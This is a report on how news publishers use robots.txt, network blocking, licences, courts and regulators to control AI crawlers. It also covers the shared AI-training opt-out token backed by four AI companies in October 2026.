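Lindsay Van Kirk, People Inc.'s senior vice president of innovation, doesn't expect to stop every scraper. She told an industry event in May 2026 that blocking adds two seconds to most scrapers' visits. Some then pay to route their requests through home internet connections to look like ordinary readers, which cuts into their profits. She argued that the delay and expense give AI companies a reason to negotiate, but Digiday doesn't report any deal that People Inc. attributes to the policy.

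The switch also broke all of People Inc.'s email syndication for about five minutes. Companies that distribute its articles by email automatically check that each link works before they publish, and People Inc. had forgotten to approve those checks.

People Inc. has since begun building APIs, which let one program request data from another, for the AI companies it works with (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*). The APIs deliver clean article text, bylines and publishing details. People Inc. says about 90% of an ordinary web page is "junk" to an AI agent because it exists only to help a browser display the page. An AI partner could therefore get better data through the APIs than by scraping.

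People Inc. has not extended the policy to Google's crawlers. Its chief executive told Digiday that the company would not cut them off yet because it still depends on visits from search.

Bay City News has far fewer resources. In *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (November 2026), Nakashima reported that AI bots had ignored the outlet's request to stay away and that it had then found a way to block them. Its standard analytics could not show the problem because they record a visit only when a browser runs code on the page, and many scrapers don't run that code.

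Bay City News Labs planned to move to cloud hosting, where it could see every request, and then to agree with Cloudflare and Newspack, its publishing platform, on rules for each bot. It wants to share the resulting tools with other local newsrooms, many of which also depend on outside platforms and would struggle to build a system like People Inc.'s.

Cloudflare has made blocking simpler for sites on its network. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* reported on its plan in July 2025 to refuse AI bots unless a site's owner allows them. Digiday's *'Cloudflare is locking the door'* describes publishers celebrating a tool that blocks all AI crawlers with one click. Several publishers later told Digiday that scraping had become less of a problem as a direct result. But in TollBit's logs for the end of 2025, about 30% of AI bot requests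 still went to pages that robots.txt disallowed.

Other publishers have added different barriers. By early 2024, 404 Media, which had four full-time staff, required readers to give an email address before opening an article, because its founders didn't want to add a new rule for every new AI bot. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Candr Media, which publishes Trusted Reviews, has written search-only contracts into its website's terms.

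### Licences that do not match robots.txt

A publisher can license its articles to an AI company and still block that company's bots. FT Strategies compared publishers' robots.txt files with a list of 48 publicly known relationships between publishers and technology companies. Only 30 of these concern AI or AI search. Another 14 are licences for Google News Showcase, which pays publishers, and four are distribution arrangements with Apple News.

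| Publisher | AI company | Publisher's robots.txt in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | OpenAI | OpenAI's bots allowed |
| Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | OpenAI's bots allowed |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | All three OpenAI bots allowed on part of the site |
| Associated Press | OpenAI | GPTBot blocked, the other two allowed on part of the site |
| USA Today | Meta | Both Meta bots blocked |
| El País | Perplexity | PerplexityBot blocked |

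FT Strategies chose these examples, so they don't show how common a mismatch is, but they do show that a publisher can block an AI company's crawlers and still have a deal with it. The publisher may supply its articles through a feed, an API or an archive, in which case the AI company doesn't need to crawl the site. This may be true of the Associated Press, whose deal with OpenAI Bay City News Labs describes as a licence to a text archive plus access to technology.

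Contracts also tend to define what an AI company may do with the articles rather than which bot may collect them. According to FT Strategies, a deal may cover training but not live answers, or only certain titles, countries or products. Publishers can't express most of these terms in a robots.txt file.

Many publishers allow OpenAI's search bot without a licence, often because they want to appear in ChatGPT. A robots.txt file that allows the bot therefore doesn't show that a licence exists.

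### What AI companies have paid

The best evidence of payment comes from a few large licences. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Bay City News Labs puts News Corp's deal with Meta at up to $50 million a year for three years. The cash from such deals may be less than their headline value, because publishers often receive part of the payment as subsidised access to AI tools, according to Digiday's *Tech credits count for (some) compensation in publishers’ AI deals*.

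Small publishers are unlikely to get such a deal on their own. One media company's chief executive told Digiday that the company was a "free rider", too small to sue OpenAI and hoping to benefit from working with companies such as Cloudflare and TollBit. Some publishers are trying to strengthen their negotiating position by acting together. The SPUR Coalition, which is developing shared standards for licensing, grew from six members to 36 in June 2026.

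Pay-per-crawl could in principle include smaller sites. Under Cloudflare's scheme, the publisher sets a fee that an AI company must pay before its bot can fetch a page. This requires network-level blocking, since few companies will pay for pages they can take for free. There seem to be no published figures on how much publishers have earned from it.

A fee per visit also has a weakness, because an AI company can pay for a page once and reuse its copy in many answers. Davies, in *AI payouts may be entering a new era*, describes pay-per-query as an alternative, in which payment depends on the questions an AI product answers. Digiday's *Publishers catch new vibes from Meta on AI licensing* reports a broader move towards payment by use. Microsoft's marketplace, for example, pays publishers when their articles inform an AI answer, but it had only eight publishers when Playwire described it.

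IAB Tech Lab is developing Content Monetisation Protocols (CoMP), an open standard for paid access. AI companies would get articles through APIs, in a consistent format and under the publisher's conditions, instead of crawling web pages. Google, Microsoft and Meta joined a working group in October 2025. But Katsur told publishers in January 2026 that he had heard nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, whose bots account for eight of the 11 names in BuzzStream's study.

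## What weight courts, regulators and standards bodies give to a block

A robots.txt block carries the most legal weight in the European Union, where copyright law lets publishers refuse text and data mining by machine-readable means. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the file does not control access to a site, so a bot does not break the law merely by ignoring it. British copyright law gives a block no formal role, but the UK's competition regulator has required Google to let publishers keep their pages out of its AI answers.

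On 30 October 2026, four AI companies backed a single entry that publishers can add to the file to refuse AI training by every participating company.

### The EU's opt-out from text and data mining

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company seeking profit, to copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. This permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for online content. Article 3 separately allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research, and rightsholders cannot refuse.

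The directive is older than ChatGPT, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies it to AI training by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. Neither law mentions robots.txt, so courts have had to decide what counts as a reservation.

The news publisher DPG Media sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring company, and argued that DPG's robots.txt file reserved its rights. The file refused certain AI bots by name, including GPTBot, but not HowardsHome's. In October 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that the file did not reserve DPG's rights against HowardsHome.

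If other courts agree, a list of named bots reserves a publisher's rights only against the companies on the list. Known Agents found that leading publishers' rules cover only about a fifth of the known bots that collect data for AI.

German courts have differed on whether a refusal written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had included one of his pictures in a dataset, and relied on a stock photo site's terms, which forbade automated access. LAION won at trial and on appeal. The Hamburg Regional Court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language might count, since software can now interpret it. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025, finding no proof that software could do so in 2021, when LAION used the picture. A robots.txt rule should avoid this problem, because bots have read the format since the 1990s.

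In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. The court found that Article 4's exception for text and data mining did not cover memorised text. On that reasoning, a publisher whose articles a model can reproduce could have a claim even if it had never blocked AI bots.

In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Google infringes copyright when it trains its chatbot on the pages of a news publisher, Like Company, and the chatbot summarises them for users. The case was the Court's first on generative AI and copyright.

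### The code of practice on general-purpose AI

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its copyright chapter commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt when collecting training data. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are widely used. The code encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure refusing AI training does not harm a site's place in search results.

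Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the code, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain the robots.txt commitment.

If a company that signed the code ignores robots.txt, that could count against it under the AI Act. But the Commission enforces the Act, and a publisher cannot sue an AI company for breaking a voluntary code. The commitment also concerns the collection of training data, so it gives publishers little protection against user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User.

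### Why ignoring robots.txt is not infringement in the US

American copyright law has no equivalent of the Article 4 opt-out. If an AI company copies an article without permission, the main question is whether the copying is fair use, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copy and its effect on the market for the original. A robots.txt rule does not decide that question, but a publisher could use it as evidence that the company knew the publisher objected, or that the publisher was trying to sell licences.

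Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in April 2025. It argued, among other claims, that OpenAI had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by scraping pages that robots.txt disallowed. The Act forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure, such as a password, qualifies if its ordinary operation requires visitors to supply information or carry out a process, with the owner's authority, before they can reach the work.

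Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025. He reasoned that a bot does not need to do anything to get past robots.txt, and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". His reasoning fits the robots.txt standard, which says its rules do not authorise access. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a district court. The ruling also left open whether OpenAI had infringed copyright by copying the articles.

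Network-level blocking is more likely to qualify for protection under the same law because it refuses the request. In late 2025, Reddit and Google both brought circumvention claims against companies they accused of evading technical barriers to scrape Google's search results. A publisher that expects to go to court in the US therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to back up robots.txt with network-level blocking.

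The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers followed. Judge Sidney Stein let the main infringement claims go ahead in 2025, but by the end of that year no court had decided whether training a chatbot on news articles is fair use.

The fair-use rulings of 2025 concerned text other than news, and they reached different results. In February, a judge rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. In June, two judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The judge in Anthropic's case also held that fair use did not cover building a library of pirated books. The judge in Meta's case said the company had won largely because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Newspapers may find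 such evidence easier to produce, since chatbots answer questions about the same day's news.

OpenAI still makes the fair use argument. On the day it backed the shared training opt-out, which it called a "voluntary effort", it also published an article titled *Fair use benefits everyone*.

### UK copyright law

The UK permits text and data mining without a licence only for non-commercial research, so a newspaper does not need to opt out of commercial AI training there to keep its right to refuse.

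That right is hard to use against models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court then ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a commercial copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Publishers would then have needed a robots.txt rule or something similar to keep a right they now have automatically, and many objected. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025, left the law on this point unchanged but required ministers to report on the options within nine months.

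### Regulators and Google's AI answers

Competition law has given publishers a more useful way to refuse Google's AI answers than copyright law has. Publishers had complained that they could not use robots.txt to opt out of AI Overviews without also opting out of Google Search.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained the power to set rules for Google Search in October 2025, when it found that Google had "strategic market status". It opened a consultation on 28 January 2026. Google announced the same day that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of its AI features specifically, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026) reported. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* called the topic complex because the controls can affect how people find websites.

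The CMA imposed its requirement in June. According to ConfigDeck's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, Google must let publishers withhold their content from AI search features and AI model training, and must not lower their ranking for doing so. Google began testing its Search Console switch with British sites that week.

According to Google's help pages, owners can set the switch separately for any part of a site they have registered in Search Console. A newspaper could in principle keep its recipes in AI Overviews and remove its news. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes that Google may still use the excluded pages to run Search as a whole, including to help its systems understand the language in people's queries.

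Publishers had little data to guide the decision at first. Southern (2026) wrote in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google's new reports on AI features showed publishers how often their pages had appeared in those features, but not how many readers had clicked through.

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and without letting them refuse and still appear in Search. The worldwide switch partly addresses the complaint about refusal, but not the one about payment.

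### How the training opt-out token works

Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted the shared training opt-out to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on 30 October 2026. His draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing robots.txt format. The site owner writes an ordinary group of rules, but the "User-agent" line holds a name that stands for a purpose, not a bot:

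```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-releases/
```

Under these rules, the site refuses AI training on everything except its press releases. The longest matching rule applies, as it does for ordinary bots, so the refusal covers an article at /news/budget.html. The site uses the "Allow" line to express a preference in favour of training on the press releases.

The site uses the token to ask companies not to train on the budget article once they have it. A rule against Google-Extended works similarly but applies only to Google. No bot visits under the token's name, so the token does not keep any bot out, and GPTBot may still fetch the article unless another rule stops it.

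The token also works separately from the wildcard. If a site's only rule is `Disallow: /` for all bots, the owner has asked every bot to stay away but has expressed no preference through the token. The specification.website page *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists using the token to block a crawler as a common mistake.

Publishers who use the token don't have to keep up with new bots, as they would if they named each one. A site that adds the token in 2027 would refuse training by any company that joins the scheme later, without needing to know what that company calls its bot. The token might also meet the Amsterdam court's objection to a list that covers only named bots, because it doesn't name any. No court appears to have considered the token yet.

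A drawback is that publishers can't check whether companies comply. They can see in their server logs whether GPTBot opened a closed page, but not whether OpenAI trained on a page the bot was allowed to open.

### What each company has promised

*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares the four companies' announcements, which came out on the same day but had different timetables.

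| Company | When it will honour the token | How it fits with the company's other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No start date given | A rule naming ClaudeBot takes precedence |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing rules for its bots still apply |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate preference for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | A rule naming Google-Extended takes precedence |
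| Meta | No commitment | |

Kelley wrote on the IETF's mailing list on 30 October that Anthropic had "already started implementing" support, but he did not say when it would be live.

The companies also give the token different meanings. OpenAI will treat it as a refusal of "foundational generative AI training". Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, which also covers grounding in Gemini (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). A newspaper that adds the token only to refuse training could therefore disappear from Gemini's answers. Naming Google-Extended separately doesn't solve this, because the newspaper would still have to refuse both uses or accept both.

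Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, quotes Microsoft as offering sites choices about "training, grounding, or both" that leave them eligible for Bing's search results. Microsoft warns that refusing grounding could make a publisher less visible in AI products.

Some publishers now opt out of Microsoft's AI uses with page instructions called NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo and Sasson both report that Microsoft will stop treating these as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so those publishers will have to act to keep their opt-out. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February, but that is the day the new preferences take effect.

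Meta has not joined. Abu-Fadel reports that its spokesperson, Andy Stone, wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences about their content. But Meta has not said it will follow this one.

### Objections to the token

Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition of publishers, objects that the draft treats training as allowed unless a publisher refuses. This is partly a matter of interpretation, because under the draft a site without the token has expressed no preference, which is different from agreeing. The difference may not help publishers much in practice, since a company that believes it may train on public pages will continue until a site refuses. EU law already allows commercial mining unless a publisher opts out. The objection is stronger in the UK, where publishers do not have to opt out, because widespread use of the token could make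 opting out seem normal.

Springer also said that for companies to adopt a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Anyone can submit such a draft, and Cooper writes that more than 1,000 arrive each year. This one has no official status, but she argues that this may not matter if the largest search and AI companies follow it and site owners change their files to match. The companies could reply that publishers get a working opt-out months or years sooner. But publishers had little say in how it works.

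Paul Bannister is chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites. He called the token "window dressing", because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. This seems the most serious objection, since so many copies of news articles already exist outside publishers' sites. A preference about use could in theory cover those copies, since a developer could check the original site's robots.txt before training on its text. None of the four companies has promised to do that. Microsoft will apply the preferences as it crawls, so the status of pages it has already stored probably won't change until Microsoft crawls them again.

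Bannister still sees some value in the token, as "one other arrow" for publishers that already need many.

The token covers only training, but publishers also want a say over live answers. This gap matters more as licensing money moves towards retrieval. OpenAI replies that its existing bot controls remain, so a publisher can still block OAI-SearchBot. Microsoft's grounding preference and Google's broad reading of the token also cover some live answers. A publisher that wants to refuse retrieval everywhere must still deal with each company separately, and OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

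Cooper regrets that Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market, did not back a simple way for sites to accept search and refuse AI training. She argues that they could have done so, and a definition of search was already available.

### The IETF's unfinished AI Preferences work

That definition comes from AI Preferences, an IETF working group that has worked for nearly two years on a common language for stating what companies may do with web pages. The group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses and the other specifying how a site attaches its preferences to its pages.

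Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose a new line for robots.txt called Content-Usage. A site could write:

```
User-Agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Bots check the "Disallow" line for which pages they may fetch, and then the Content-Usage line for what their operators may do with those pages. Here a bot may fetch the news but not the account pages, and the publisher asks the bot's operator not to train on the news. The account pages have no stated preference because no bot should fetch them. Kelley's token needs a separate group but lets a publisher state a preference about any page, whether or not bots may fetch it.

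Under the Content-Usage proposal, a site can also send its preference with each page, in the part of the server's response that browsers don't display. A change in preference would not apply to copies a bot had already fetched. If a newspaper began refusing training in March, the refusal would cover an article only once the bot had read the updated robots.txt file and fetched the article again.

The two proposals do nearly the same job for training and differ mainly in whether existing software can read them. Sasson notes that Google's robots.txt software skips lines it doesn't recognise, and a bot that does the same would ignore a new Content-Usage line until its operator updated it. Software that can look up rules for GPTBot can look up rules for Kelley's token in the same way, which Cooper considers the token's key advantage.

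The working group's proposals have moved slowly. The October 2025 version of the Content-Usage draft expired in May 2026. IETF drafts expire automatically after six months, so this shows delay more than rejection. In August, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* described the draft as lapsed and found it in use only in its authors' demonstrations. The August version of the definitions, *AI Preference Vocabulary* by Keller and Thomson (2026), carried a warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

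Cooper reports that by November the group had nearly settled what counts as AI training and had mostly agreed, provisionally, on what counts as search. It was still arguing about a broader category that would cover grounding and other uses of a page after training. The token covers training, where the group was closest to agreement, which helps explain why the companies could adopt it quickly and why it leaves out retrieval.

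### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare, too, introduced its own robots.txt signals without waiting for the IETF. Allen's *Giving users choice with Cloudflare’s new Content Signals Policy* describes a line with three settings. "Search" covers links and short extracts but not AI summaries, "ai-input" covers grounding and other live use in AI answers, and "ai-train" covers training. A site can answer yes or no to each, or omit it to express no preference. Cloudflare also proposed the idea to the IETF in *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025).

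When Cloudflare launched the policy, it already managed the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had chosen to refuse AI training. It said it would add `search=yes, ai-train=no` to all of them. It left out "ai-input" because it did not know what those owners wanted for that setting. Most of the sites Cloudflare reached this way therefore lack the setting that would fill the token's biggest gap.

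Cloudflare includes legal wording for Content Signals as a comment in the file. According to this wording, visitors accept the signals as a condition of using the site, and any restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU directive. The reference to Article 4 seems useful in Europe, since it makes the site's intention clear and the signal itself is machine-readable. It is more doubtful that a bot's operator agrees to the conditions by visiting, because bots ignore comments and the operator could argue that it never saw the terms.

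Allen presents the signals as preferences that some companies may ignore, and recommends combining them with network-level blocking, which Cloudflare sells.

### What a count like the 79% would measure

BuzzStream's method would miss the token because it searched only for 11 bot names. A newspaper that replaced its long list with the token alone would drop out of the 79%, even though it had refused training by four companies. The table shows the results for a few other files once those companies all follow the token.

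| Rules in the file | Counted among the 79%? | Position on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot disallowed, no token | Yes | Refuses OpenAI only |
| Token disallowed, no bots named | No | Refuses all four companies, but their bots may still fetch pages |
| Token disallowed, Google-Extended allowed | No | Refuses the other three, while Google may train |
| Token allowed, CCBot disallowed | Yes | Agrees to training, but keeps Common Crawl's bot out |

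Adding the token to the list of names would mix requests not to fetch a page with requests not to train on it. The two can conflict within one file, as the last row shows, so a researcher would need to work out each company's position separately.

The token also makes the share of sites that block "at least one" name a weaker measure. Sites that block any of BuzzStream's six training names block 4.9 of them on average, and a list that long shows some effort to keep many companies out. With the token, a site can refuse several companies in one entry, and a hosting service could add that entry to thousands of sites by default.

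Publishers have good reason to keep their lists for now. Neither Common Crawl nor Apple was among the four companies, so a site that replaced its list with the token would let in CCBot, the bot that top news sites block most. GPTBot and ClaudeBot could also fetch its pages again, which would use the publisher's server capacity even if their operators didn't train on the text.

If most publishers add the token to their existing rules, the 79% will barely change. A large fall in 2027 could mean that publishers had begun to give AI companies access, or only that they were blocking them with the token instead of longer rules. The 71% for retrieval bots should change less, because publishers still have to name most of those bots to block them.
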